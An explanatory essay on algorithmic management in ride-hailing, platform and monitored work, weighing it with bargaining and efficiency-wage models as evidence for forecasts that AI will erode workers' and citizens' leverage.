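# Algorithmic Management as Evidence on Whether Workers and Citizens Will Lose Leverage

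## What algorithmic management is and what gives workers leverage

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, schedule, evaluate, pay and dismiss workers. Examples include a ride-hailing app that picks the driver for each trip, a program that draws up a shop's weekly shifts, and one that times a warehouse worker between items. Researchers disagree about how much the practice has weakened workers against the firms they work for. Some writers on AI risk forecast a much larger loss, in which workers and citizens can no longer demand anything because nobody needs their labor. Whether the present cases are evidence for or against that forecast depends on what the software changes and on what gives workers the power to win concessions.

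Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) coined the term "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines*. They used it for software that takes over managers' functions, together with the "institutional devices" that support it, which can include company rules. They interviewed 21 drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, where three features of the apps stood in for a human boss. The app matched each passenger to a driver, usually the nearest, who had 15 seconds to accept. A colored map showed where fares had risen, to draw drivers there. Passengers' star ratings and the driver's acceptance rate (trips accepted divided by trips offered) served as the performance review, and drivers with low figures could lose access to the app. These features allowed a few human managers in each city to oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

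The drivers kept some control over their work. The companies treated them as independent contractors, and the drivers chose when and where to drive. Some switched the app off on the way back from a long trip, or stayed away from bars to avoid drunk passengers.

### Six mechanisms

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research on such systems and sorts employers' uses of them into six mechanisms. It starts from the labor economist Richard Edwards's 1979 scheme, in which employers direct work, evaluate it and discipline the people who do it, and assigns two mechanisms to each of these tasks.

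Employers direct work by restricting and recommending. Restricting means limiting the information workers see or the actions they can take. On Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, a freelancer who typed words such as "Skype" or "email" in a chat with a client saw a reminder not to work outside the platform. Recommending means steering a decision that formally remains the worker's. One telecommunications company used a machine-learning model to advise its salespeople on what to sell and to whom. The salespeople could not see the basis for the advice, it often conflicted with their own judgment, and their pay depended on commission. They only pretended to follow it, and the company fired many of them.

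Firms evaluate workers by recording and rating their work. The parcel company UPS recorded its drivers' work in enough detail to calculate that saving one minute per driver per day was worth almost $15 million. Rating turns records and opinions into a score. One firm gave each contractor a "kharma" score based on ratings from managers, colleagues and clients and on how well the contractor kept to budgets and deadlines. Contractors with higher scores got better access to new projects.

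Employers use algorithms to discipline workers by replacing and rewarding them. Uber and Lyft could immediately cut off drivers with low passenger ratings and low acceptance rates, and replace them with others. Rewarding means that workers' behavior quickly affects their pay or access to further work. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, most tasks paid about $1 to $2 an hour, while a few paid as much as $10 to $20 and were taken quickly. Workers could skip the low-paying tasks and gamble on getting a better-paid one.

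Kellogg and her co-authors use "replacing" to mean that an employer dismisses a worker and substitutes another person. They explicitly exclude the automation of jobs, which is what most people now take the word to mean. When Uber cuts off a driver, for example, that driver loses the work, but Uber still needs someone to drive.

Little of this is new in kind. On an assembly line, machinery set the pace, and workers kept up because people waiting for a job could replace them. According to Kellogg and colleagues, the newer systems differ in that they can record more, respond immediately, use input from several parties (including customers), and hide how they work from the people they manage. Hiding this makes bargaining harder, because workers can hardly dispute a score if they don't know how it is calculated.

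### How common it is

Estimates range from about one firm in seven to nine in ten, and most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. The highest figures come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. For the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries, through their mid-level managers. A firm counted as a user if it had any one of 15 tools. Four of these instruct workers, for instance by allocating schedules, and four evaluate them. The other seven monitor:

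- completion of work
- work time
- work speed
- the content or tone of calls and emails
- location
- fatigue or alertness
- health and safety

On that count, 90% of US managers said their firm used algorithmic management, against an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. These are shares of firms, so they do not show what share of workers is affected. The definition is also very wide, as the OECD acknowledges in its policy brief on the survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* It includes tools that do not use AI and software that only collects data on workers. Tools that affect a worker's livelihood more directly are rarer outside the United States. In the four European countries, 35% of firms used evaluation tools, and across all six countries only 14% used software to sanction poor performance. US firms also tend to use more of the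 tools, with more than three-quarters of US managers reporting ten or more of the 15.

Workers give lower figures. For *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, Hertel-Fernandez (2024) asked 1,273 US workers how regularly their organization monitored them. Counting those who answered "some" or "all of the time", 37% reported electronic tracking of their productivity, 45% reported cameras, and 27% reported tracking of their location. Among those who use computers or phones at work, 52% reported monitoring of these devices. Overall, 68.5% of workers reported at least one of these four kinds of monitoring. In response to a separate question, 39.6% reported automatic assignment of tasks or schedules.

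The 68.5% could include people who reported only a shop's security camera, because the camera question covered the workplace as well as the work, so it isn't the share of workers managed by software. The 39.6% productivity figure comes closer. Both figures record perceptions, and workers may be unaware of monitoring or wrongly suspect it. The larger American Job Quality Survey of early 2025, with 18,429 respondents, gives some support to the productivity figure. About 42% of employees in that survey said their employer used technology to monitor their performance (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026, *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*). That 42% includes 16 percentage points who answered "a little", and another 17% of employees were not sure.

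European surveys disagree in the same way. EPRS (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, cites figures of 42.3% of EU workers in one 2024 survey and 14.5% of firms in another. Firm size probably explains part of the gap, because large employers monitor more and each employs more people. In Hertel-Fernandez's American sample, 88% of workers in organizations with 1,000 or more workers reported monitoring, compared with 43% in those with fewer than ten.

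So the practice is common well beyond gig work, at least in its milder forms, but this doesn't show that lost leverage is equally common. Only 31% of Hertel-Fernandez's respondents thought their organization used monitoring to discipline workers, and only 18% thought it used monitoring to discourage workers from raising problems. Union members, who should have more leverage than most, reported more monitoring than others (85% against 64%), though they may just be better informed about it.

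### Where leverage comes from

Leverage is the ability to win concessions because one can withhold something the other side needs. Workers can withhold their labor, and the strength of that threat depends on three things.

One source of leverage is the worker's fallback, which economists call the outside option. It is what she gets if negotiations fail, such as another job, unemployment benefit or savings to live on. Someone with a second offer can refuse a bad one. Software can weaken this fallback. A freelancer whose reputation consists of ratings on a single site may have to start from nothing on another, and Upwork's chat reminders discouraged freelancers from taking a client off the platform.

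Another source of leverage is how much the firm would lose without her. A specialist whose absence stops a project has leverage even if she has no other offer. In the research that Kellogg and colleagues reviewed, many online labor platforms had about three contractors for every client, so they can do without anyone who dislikes the terms. The same review cites evidence that workers with specialized skills may do better on these platforms, while less skilled workers may do worse.

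The third is the ability to act together. If one driver logs off, Uber loses almost nothing, but if all the drivers in a city log off at once, it has no rides to sell there. Workers have to find each other before they can coordinate like this. Mechanical Turk identified its workers to one another and to clients only by strings of letters and numbers, and kept them from talking on the platform. The Uber and Lyft drivers whom Lee and colleagues studied traded advice in Facebook groups and on Reddit.

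A standard formula from bargaining theory puts these pieces together. Economists know it as the Nash bargaining rule, after the mathematician John Nash:

wage = worker's fallback + bargaining share × (output − worker's fallback − firm's fallback)

Output is what an hour of the worker's labor brings in. The firm's fallback is what the firm would make in that hour without her, whether by hiring someone else, using a machine or leaving the work undone. The term in brackets is the surplus, or how much better off the two sides are together than apart. The bargaining share, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the worker.

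Suppose output is $30 an hour, the worker's fallback is $14, the firm's fallback is $0, and the two sides split the surplus equally. The surplus is $30 − $14 − $0 = $16. The worker gets her fallback plus half the surplus, $14 + $8 = $22, and the firm gets the other $8.

Her fallback affects her wage even if she never uses it. If she and the firm split the gains from their deal equally, each dollar her fallback loses takes 50 cents off her pay. A better fallback for the firm also lowers her wage. Workers can raise their pay by acting together, because a joint walkout weakens the firm's fallback and a well-run union may also secure them a larger share of the gains.

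The formula fits some jobs badly. A driver with 15 seconds to accept or refuse a trip is not bargaining over the surplus. When the firm sets the terms and the worker can only accept or leave, her share is close to zero and the wage falls toward the fallback, $14 in the example. The formula also leaves out effort. If the firm still pays $22 but makes the hour faster and more tiring, the worker is worse off on the same pay. Among the workers Hertel-Fernandez surveyed, 46% of those under constant productivity monitoring said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those not monitored in this way. The gap remained after he adjusted for industry, occupation, employer size and other characteristics, but a single survey of this kind cannot show that the monitoring caused it.

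### Control and replacement

Workers can lose leverage through control or through replacement. Loss through control occurs when the firm observes, directs or prices their work more closely while still needing them. The firm may learn how little a worker will accept, make her reputation worthless elsewhere, or keep her from finding her colleagues. In the formula, these changes lower her fallback or her share, and having to work faster is a further loss. Loss through replacement occurs when the firm can produce without its workers, which raises its fallback. If the firm's fallback rises far enough, the two fallbacks add up to more than the output, and no wage is acceptable to both sides.

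A simple test is to ask what would happen if all the workers stayed home. Production would stop if the firm only controlled them, however closely it watched them, but would continue if the firm could replace them all. By this test, the "replacing" that Kellogg and her co-authors describe belongs with control, because a company that can dismiss drivers one at a time weakens each of them but still depends on their collective labor.

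Software that directs drivers also does work that supervisors used to do, so it can threaten the two groups with different losses. *Automated and algorithmic management is already here, invisibly shaping job quality*, a column from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, describes interviews in which the sociologists Diana Enriquez and Janet Vertesi traced what happened to that work at Uber, Lyft and Amazon. The platforms automated part of the middle manager's job and shifted much of the rest to the workers, who had to buy and maintain equipment and work out how to earn more. Customers' ratings replaced the supervisor's judgment. The software comes close to replacing middle managers, while it controls drivers and adds to the work that the company needs from them.

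Nearly all the research on algorithmic management is about workers whom firms still need, but the forecast is about people losing leverage because firms and states no longer need them. A rating system that holds down drivers' pay shows that a company can use control to weaken people it depends on. It does not by itself show that this dependence is ending, unless closer control also helps the company learn to do without them.

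## The forecast that people lose leverage when their labor is not needed

The forecast has two main versions. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) covers the economy, the state and culture, and calls the process gradual disempowerment. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI will take away most of what companies and governments gain by investing in people. In both versions, people could lose leverage even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want, whereas earlier work on AI risk mostly concerned systems that escape their makers and seize power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers learn to make AI do what its users and developers intend.

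### How people influence systems that need them

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways. They act explicitly, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and they have implicit influence because the systems run on human labor and thought.
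3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. A company can use its wealth to get favorable laws, which then bring it more wealth.
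6. If the trouble spreads, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually unable to keep themselves alive.

Votes, strikes and purchases are explicit influence, because people act to get something. People can also have implicit influence without intending to. A company that needs healthy, literate staff has a reason to want clinics and schools nearby, even if the staff never ask for them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this kind of influence because nobody has seen an economy or a state that runs without human work.

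Explicit forms of leverage often depend on people's labor being needed. Calling a strike is a deliberate act, but it hurts a company only if the company needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect unions to lose leverage as employers gain AI alternatives to their members. A union could keep all its members and its legal right to strike, yet be unable to hurt the employer by striking. People would also lose influence as consumers if they depend on wages to buy things. The argument is harder to make for voting, because ballots count the same whether or not the voter has a job.

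The forecast also distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than they do today. In the absolute case, they can no longer get what they need to live. If a worker's pay rises slightly while her employer's profits double, her share shrinks, but she can still pay the rent. Her relative loss is weak evidence about whether she will one day be unable to pay it.

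### What companies and states gain from people

Drago and Laine start from the view that powerful actors (their term for states, companies and other large organizations) look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, usually as profits or taxes, and they affect whether these actors stay in power, by voting or credibly threatening revolt.

Their example of the first reason is the technology worker. Silicon Valley companies have offered large salaries, stock options, free gourmet meals and laundry service. The laundry service probably adds little to revenue, but it might keep a programmer from leaving for a competitor. Because she has a good fallback and the company would lose a lot without her, she can ask for things that have nothing to do with her work. Drago and Laine see the same logic in public policy, where a government builds schools because educated people earn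 more and pay more tax. They add in a footnote that AI's recent progress in programming may already have weakened the technology workers' position.

If AI produces the revenue, the first reason disappears. Firms and governments would then resemble rentier states, which live off resources such as oil and need a productive population less. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

They think AI differs from earlier office technology because it would not need an operator. A company that bought laptops in the 2000s still needed analysts to use them. They imagine a system in 2030 that does any junior employee's task 20% faster and 10% better, for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A firm that keeps its junior staff would lose out to competitors that replace theirs.

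They expect firms to replace staff from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. Companies first hire fewer entry-level employees, which saves money without the unpleasantness of firing anyone. As the systems improve, entry-level hiring stops and junior hiring shrinks. Layoffs follow, perhaps when a recession or a bad quarter gives managers an excuse, and the cuts move up through management until only the top executives remain. In the forecast's last step, which they call their most speculative, the boards of a few firms might replace those executives too.

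In this forecast, the process starts in large white-collar firms because robots take longer to arrive than office software. The forecast also lists things that could slow the process, including regulation, skeptical executives, high costs and union pressure.

The forecast includes specialists, because even rare talent would offer little protection in the long run. Exceptional work is hard to buy today because few people can do it, outsiders struggle to recognize them, and many of them care about things other than pay. But anyone who can afford the computing power could run copies of an AI system with the same ability.

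The bargaining formula shows that pay can fall well before anyone loses a job. The worker in the earlier example produced $30 an hour and earned $22, with a fallback of $14. If an AI system could do her hour's work for $22, the firm would clear $30 − $22 = $8 without her, so the surplus from employing her would shrink from $16 to $8. She would get half of that on top of her fallback, for a wage of $18. If the AI cost $16, her wage would be $15. If it cost less than $14, no wage would suit both her and the firm.

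Drago and Laine don't regard any of this as certain. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they grant that cultures and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, and they expect AI to advance more slowly than the most aggressive scenarios assume. But they claim that incentives tend to prevail in the long run, and as a remedy they propose building technology that keeps people economically relevant.

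### Which claims the present cases can support

Algorithmic management is most relevant to claim 4, that AI may follow incentives that are already bad for people more effectively. Employers gained from low pay and fast work long before they had software. A platform that works out the lowest fare each driver will accept is acting on an old incentive with better information, and it can do this while it still needs every driver. A study supports claim 4 if it shows that software let a firm pursue such an incentive further than human managers could, and that workers ended up worse off. Higher output alone would not be enough, because workers may share in the gains.

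Even good evidence of this sort is incomplete, because managers generally choose what today's workplace software is for and can change their minds. A program that cuts off drivers under managers' rules mainly shows what managers can do with better tools. Kulveit and colleagues are also concerned with AI systems that take over more of the choices that managers now make.

Claim 3, that less reliance on people weakens their influence, needs different evidence, namely that a company came to depend less on a group's work and that the group lost influence as a result. Supervisors in ride-hailing fit this description better than drivers do. A supervisor can overlook a late arrival, tell her boss that a target is unreasonable, or quit. When an app takes over assigning work and rating workers, the company no longer depends on her cooperation, and the workers under her lose whatever protection her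 judgment gave them. That would be a small example of claim 3, but most of the research is about what happened to the drivers.

Drago and Laine also expect firms to replace junior office staff first, not the best-studied workers, although they mention self-driving vehicles and factory robots as threats to manual jobs. Ride-hailing nearly reverses this order, because the drivers at the bottom of the pyramid stayed.

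Pay figures alone are not enough to tell which claim a case supports. In the example above, an AI alternative costing $22 an hour lowered the worker's wage from $22 to $18. Monitoring software could lower it by the same amount without any AI alternative, by cutting her share of the surplus from a half to a quarter: $14 + ¼ × $16 = $18. But during a strike, the firm with the monitoring software would make nothing, while the firm with the AI alternative would still make $8 an hour.

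Present cases can still bear on claim 3 indirectly. Records of how people work might help firms automate that work, and workers with less bargaining power might be less able to resist automation. Drago and Laine count union pressure among the things that could slow replacement, so software that undermines unions now would remove one of those obstacles.

There may also be a stage between control and replacement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. These teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their output differs from what people working alone would have wanted. Production would still stop if everyone stayed home, but people would already have less influence over the work. If that is right, claim 3 could start to come true while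 most people still have jobs.

Neither version of the forecast rests on algorithmic management. Drago and Laine argue from trends in AI performance, economic models and the history of oil states. They use no evidence from gig work, warehouses or shift scheduling when they set out the curse and the order of replacement. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from how social systems work. As Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, their original paper contains a single chart, and that chart is based on an economic model of automation. Readers therefore largely have to make the connection to drivers and warehouse workers themselves. If the workplace evidence proved weak, the forecast would lose a possible source of support but none of its premises.

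### Whether human labor will stay valuable

The most common objection to the forecast is that people will always have something to sell. The best-known version relies on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo formalized in 1817. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates it with a master who outperforms his apprentice at every task. The master still gains by leaving the bobbin winding to the apprentice, because he can spend that time on more valuable work.

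The same reasoning applies to AI as long as AI is scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can produce $400 worth of drug research or do bookkeeping that would take a person four hours. If a firm uses the computer for bookkeeping, it gives up $400 of research, or $100 for each human hour it saves. It would do better to pay a bookkeeper anything up to $100 an hour, even though she takes four times as long.

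But the $100 depends on how much computing there is. If firms build so many data centers that an extra hour of computing earns only $40, the most they would pay the bookkeeper is $10, which is below the $14 fallback in the earlier example. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, from December 2024, quotes a version of the argument that relies on a limited supply of chips. It replies that AI may also do better work. A patient who could have an AI surgeon would be unlikely to choose a worse human surgeon just because the AI could be used elsewhere.

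Comparative advantage can guarantee that some useful work remains for people, but it does not set the wage. A researcher on gradual disempowerment makes this point in *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 reply to the writer David Oks, who had called the panic about jobs overblown. The reply accepts that people working with AI often outperform AI alone today, but argues that they could stay employed and still lose pay and bargaining power while the owners of AI take most of the gains. One commenter objected that AI would probably make goods cheaper too, so the effect on workers depends on whether wages or prices fall faster. This is a fair objection to predictions of poverty, but it does less to answer the worry about leverage, since cheaper goods do not give people anything to withhold.

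In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) defends the optimistic view against the objection that engines put horses out of work, even though horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something. Tabarrok answers that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. He adds that people can use new technology to become more productive, and that they own the AI systems and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. Mowshowitz and the researcher Matthew Barnett accept that labor will keep some value but, as Tabarrok acknowledges, think AI could push that value below the cost of staying alive.

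Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, guesses that there is about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. AI could add so much labor that capital becomes the scarce input and most income goes to its owners, or most income could go to the owners of fixed resources such as land. AI systems could also work for less than people need to feed themselves. Barnett thinks wages will more likely than not stay above subsistence until 2045, partly because he expects technology to keep complementing human work for a while.

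Another form of the objection is that some tasks will resist automation. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled this in 2024, and Nottingham uses their work to identify what the forecast assumes. In their business-as-usual scenario, the complexity of economic tasks has no upper limit, so there are always tasks that machines cannot yet do, and people keep their share of income at least initially. In the scenario behind the chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, complexity has an upper limit, and once AI reaches it, machines can do every task and labor's share of income collapses. In another scenario, which Drago and Laine mention, the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop but later recover.

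Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI, unlike earlier machines, can replace human thinking as well as labor. The reply to Oks makes a similar point about new jobs. When machines took over farm and factory work, people moved into work that needed more thought, and AI is now learning to do that work. This is a good reason not to count on the historical pattern, but it does not show that the ceiling exists. If useful tasks keep getting harder as AI improves, people could remain necessary for a long time.

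Oks also argued that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others, so people remain useful wherever an organization moves at a human pace. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* calls this Oks's strongest argument, but argues that it holds for 2026–2029 and much less for 2030–2034, because new companies built around AI could avoid the old bottlenecks. Those dates come from the author's own modeling.

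Some work may survive because customers want a person to do it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine agree that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but they argue that nobody powerful would have a reason to fund the school. Parents who had lost their wages could not pay for it, and the state would no longer profit from educated citizens.

This reply assumes that ordinary people have little income apart from wages and cannot make the government spend on them. If they own shares in AI companies, or can vote for a tax on them, they can still hire teachers. Tabarrok assumes that people will own the machines, but this would help most workers only if ownership were broad. The question is then who gets the money, which no estimate of AI's abilities can settle. *How to Count AIs (2026)*, a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment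 will be political, since people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would dispute how much that power matters once the state no longer depends on its citizens' work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The forecast does depend on AI improving until it can do most of the work people are now paid for. If progress were interrupted before then, firms would have automated only part of their work and would still need staff. Those staff could still have lost leverage, but less than the forecast describes.

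Workers can also fare badly for decades while the economy still needs their labor. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) cite Britain from about 1790 to 1830, when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Power looms displaced hand-weavers, and workers eventually found jobs in the mechanized factories. Irwin and colleagues follow the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who hold that new technology brings broad prosperity only if it raises workers' marginal productivity and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

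## The view that firms gain power over workers they still need

The owners of Britain's early mills paid their workers little, even though the mills could not run without them. Many people who study algorithmic management think firms are now doing something similar, using software to pay less and demand more of workers they still depend on.

Dubal (2023), in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, agrees with the labor law scholars Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano that the supposed disappearance of work is less urgent than what algorithmic management does to the work that remains. She also quotes two other legal scholars on where firms' power comes from. Matthew Bodie attributes it to data, because an employer can pool and learn from all its workers' records, while a single worker can do little with her own. Brishen Rogers says that labor and employment laws encourage employers to use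 new technology to exert power over workers.

These scholars wrote before *The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, so they were not answering the forecast. But their work supports the objection that a firm exploits workers only while it needs their labor.

### Exploitation presupposes need

A firm gains by underpaying someone only if her work brings in more than she costs. If the firm had a much cheaper way to get the same work done, it would do better to let her go than to trim her pay. So when a company goes to great lengths to make people work longer for less, it probably still depends on them, and uses its software to manage that dependence rather than end it.

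Uber in its early years fits this description. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, drew on nine months of posts from five online forums for drivers and on interviews with seven drivers. They trace much of Uber's power to information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows things the other does not. The app did not show drivers a trip's destination or fare before they accepted it. One driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, complained that he might drive 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, a trip at the minimum fare of $5 left the driver with $3.20 at most, before expenses.

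A driver who cannot see what a trip pays cannot compare it with her other options. If drivers had known the pay, they could have refused the worst trips, and Uber might have had to pay more to fill them. Hiding the destination can also protect passengers, because drivers cannot refuse people because of where they live. But drivers still bore the cost of unprofitable trips, and they risked losing access to the app if they canceled one.

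Uber worked hard to keep people driving. Its US workforce grew from 160,000 drivers in 2014 to 400,000 a year later, although only slightly more than half of those who joined in 2013 were still active about a year on. When drivers tried to log off, Uber told them demand was high and asked if they were sure. It also offered some drivers guaranteed hourly earnings, typically if they accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip every hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of each hour. Uber would have had little reason to do any of this if it could have moved passengers without drivers.

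Rosenblat and Stark warn that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers. Their study is better evidence of how the app worked than of how much a typical driver lost. Uber has since changed the app. In California, it began showing drivers a fare in advance in 2022, but according to Dubal, drivers still do not know how Uber calculates it.

The objection is also incomplete, because a firm can keep employing people while needing them less. In the earlier bargaining example, an AI alternative lowered the worker's wage even though she kept her job. Uber's recruiting shows that it needed drivers in 2015, but not how long that need will last. Drago and Laine could accept everything Rosenblat and Stark found and still expect that need to end. The objection is a good reason not to count Uber's treatment of its drivers as an early case of replacement, but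 it isn't evidence that replacement won't come.

### How closer monitoring lowers pay

Before the 1980s, a trucking company usually had only a vague idea of where its drivers were. Satellite tracking let companies locate them more precisely. The job took the same skills as before, but drivers had less chance to take advantage of slack in the schedule, and the company could see where to remove it. Guy and Skott (2005), in *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality*, use this as a nearly pure example of technology that reduces workers' power.

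The theory of efficiency wages explains how such tracking can affect pay. An efficiency wage is pay above the worker's fallback, which a firm offers so that she has something to lose if it catches her slacking. In the best-known version, which Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984, the lowest wage that sustains effort is:

w = z + e + (e/q)(a + b + r)

The letters stand for:

- w: the wage
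- z: the worker's income when out of work
- e: what the effort of doing the job costs her, in money terms
- q: the rate at which the firm catches shirking
- a: the rate at which people out of work find new jobs
- b: the rate at which people lose jobs for ordinary reasons, such as a closure
- r: the discount rate, or how much less she values money that comes later

The formula follows from the worker's choice of whether to shirk. If she shirks, she saves e a year but runs a risk of q a year that the firm will catch and dismiss her. She therefore gains nothing by shirking if the job is worth at least e/q more to her than being out of work.

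Each year on the job, she is better off by w − e − z. This advantage may not last, because she might lose the job anyway, or might soon have found another if she were out of work. She also cares less about later years. The job is therefore worth (w − e − z)/(a + b + r) more to her than being out of work. Setting this equal to e/q and solving for w gives the formula.

Suppose z is 10, e is 4 and a + b + r is 0.5, with money in thousands of dollars a year. If q is 0.5, the firm takes two years on average to catch someone shirking, and it must pay 10 + 4 + (4/0.5) × 0.5 = 18. If monitoring software raises q to 2, the average falls to six months and the wage falls to 10 + 4 + (4/2) × 0.5 = 15, so the worker earns $3,000 less a year for the same job. Even perfect monitoring could not push the wage below 14, because below that she would be better off not working.

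These numbers are only illustrative, and they hold the job-finding rate, a, fixed. If cheaper labor led firms to hire more people, unemployed workers would find jobs sooner and a would rise. If a rose enough to bring a + b + r up to 1, for example, the wage would be 16 instead of 15.

The firm needs the worker as much at $15 an hour as it did at $18. She has lost only the extra pay she got because the firm could not see what she was doing. In the example, the software cuts the job's value to her, compared with being out of work, from $8,000 to $2,000. Dismissal is therefore a smaller threat, even though it would come sooner if she shirked. A group of such workers might be more willing to walk out together if they had enough savings to live on.

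### How work can intensify while jobs disappear

In the Shapiro-Stiglitz formula, a worker either puts in a fixed amount of effort or shirks. In *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, Skott and Guy (2007) let workers choose how hard to work. A technology is "power-biased" if it shifts income by changing who can monitor or discipline whom, whether or not it raises output.

Skott and Guy modeled two groups of workers who differ only in how easily firms can monitor them, and calculated what would happen to both if firms' ability to monitor one group increased tenfold. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one group's work with the other's. When the elasticity is low, firms need the two groups in nearly fixed proportions, as a kitchen needs both cooks and dishwashers.

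| | Effort of monitored group | Wage of monitored group | Unemployment in monitored group | Wage of other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.45 | 4.45 | 21% | 4.45 |
| After, elasticity 1 | 0.72 | 5.73 | 18% | 5.90 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.63 | 19% | 6.73 |
| After, elasticity 0.09 | 0.61 | 2.55 | 25% | 8.11 |

*Wages are multiples of the unemployment benefit.*

The monitored group works harder in every case. When the elasticity is 1, its members also earn more, and more of them have jobs. They are better off even after accounting for the extra effort, because firms that can see what people do waste less on preventing shirking, and workers get some of the gain.

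With an elasticity of 0.09, the wage of the group that works faster falls by 43% and its unemployment rises, while the other group's wage nearly doubles. If every dishwasher works a third faster and the number of cooks stays the same, the kitchen needs fewer dishwashers, so they compete for fewer jobs and their pay falls.

Monitoring can bring harder work, lower pay and higher unemployment together, but only if one group's work is hard to substitute for the other's. Skott and Guy think the realistic elasticity of substitution is below 1, because estimates for workers with different levels of skill are very low. They knew of no estimates for groups with different amounts of power. With an elasticity of 0.5, the monitored group works about 50% harder for 4% more pay, while the other group's pay rises by half. The monitored workers would clearly lose relative to the other group, though they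 would be slightly better off by the model's measure of welfare.

The model also supports the claim that workers can lose badly while firms still need them. Monitored workers do worst when the other group is least able to take over their work. If they all stayed home, output would fall to zero. They cannot use this leverage because the model leaves out collective action and each worker deals with the firm alone. Unemployment rises because each worker does more, and the firm still cannot produce without them.

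Guy and Skott also argue, in an earlier paper, that firms may profit from monitoring technology that makes production less efficient. In one of their examples, a new technology improves monitoring but reduces the output from a given amount of work by 25%. Profits still rise from 1.40 to 1.54, because workers put in more effort and their wage falls from 4.91 to 4.12. When the same improvement in monitoring comes with no loss of efficiency, the wage rises to 5.53. A firm's decision to buy monitoring software therefore does not show that the software makes production more efficient or that workers will lose.

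### Pay set worker by worker

Firms can also gain by paying each person differently. Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on location, behavior, demand and the like. She includes decisions about which driver gets which trip, because drivers usually earn nothing while waiting. In the most ambitious form of the practice, the firm estimates the least each worker will accept and offers that amount.

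Suppose a platform collects $20 for each trip before paying the driver. Three drivers are available, and the least they would accept is $10, $14 and $18. If the platform has to pay everyone the same, it earns the most by paying $14. Two drivers accept, and the platform keeps $6 on each trip, or $12 in total. The driver who would have accepted $10 gets $4 more than that.

If the platform knows each driver's minimum, it pays them $10, $14 and $18. All three now drive, and the platform keeps $10 + $6 + $2 = $18. One more passenger gets a ride, so the total gain rises from $16 to $18, but the drivers' share falls from $4 to nothing. Average pay per trip is $14 in both cases, so the change would not show up in a study of average pay alone.

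The platform has to infer these minimums from the offers drivers accept and refuse, so drivers can hide them by refusing. If the platform doesn't know whether a driver's minimum is $10 or $18, it might offer her $13. If she accepts, it learns that her minimum is $10 and offers her that from then on. If she refuses, it concludes that her minimum is $18 and offers that next time. By refusing, a driver whose minimum is $10 gives up $3 above her minimum now to get $8 above it on the next trip. She will do this if she can wait for the money, but if her rent is due today, she may have to accept. The platform can therefore learn a driver's minimum most easily when she has the least to fall back on.

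In 1988, the economists Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole analyzed the reverse of this problem, in which a seller tries to learn what a buyer will pay. In a long enough relationship, the buyer has so much reason to hide this that the seller can hardly tailor prices at all. But platforms can discourage workers from hiding the lowest pay they would accept by penalizing them for turning down offers. When Rosenblat and Stark did their research, Uber required drivers to accept a high share of requests, such as 80% or 90%. However, a driver who accepts a trip only to keep her account reveals less about her minimum.

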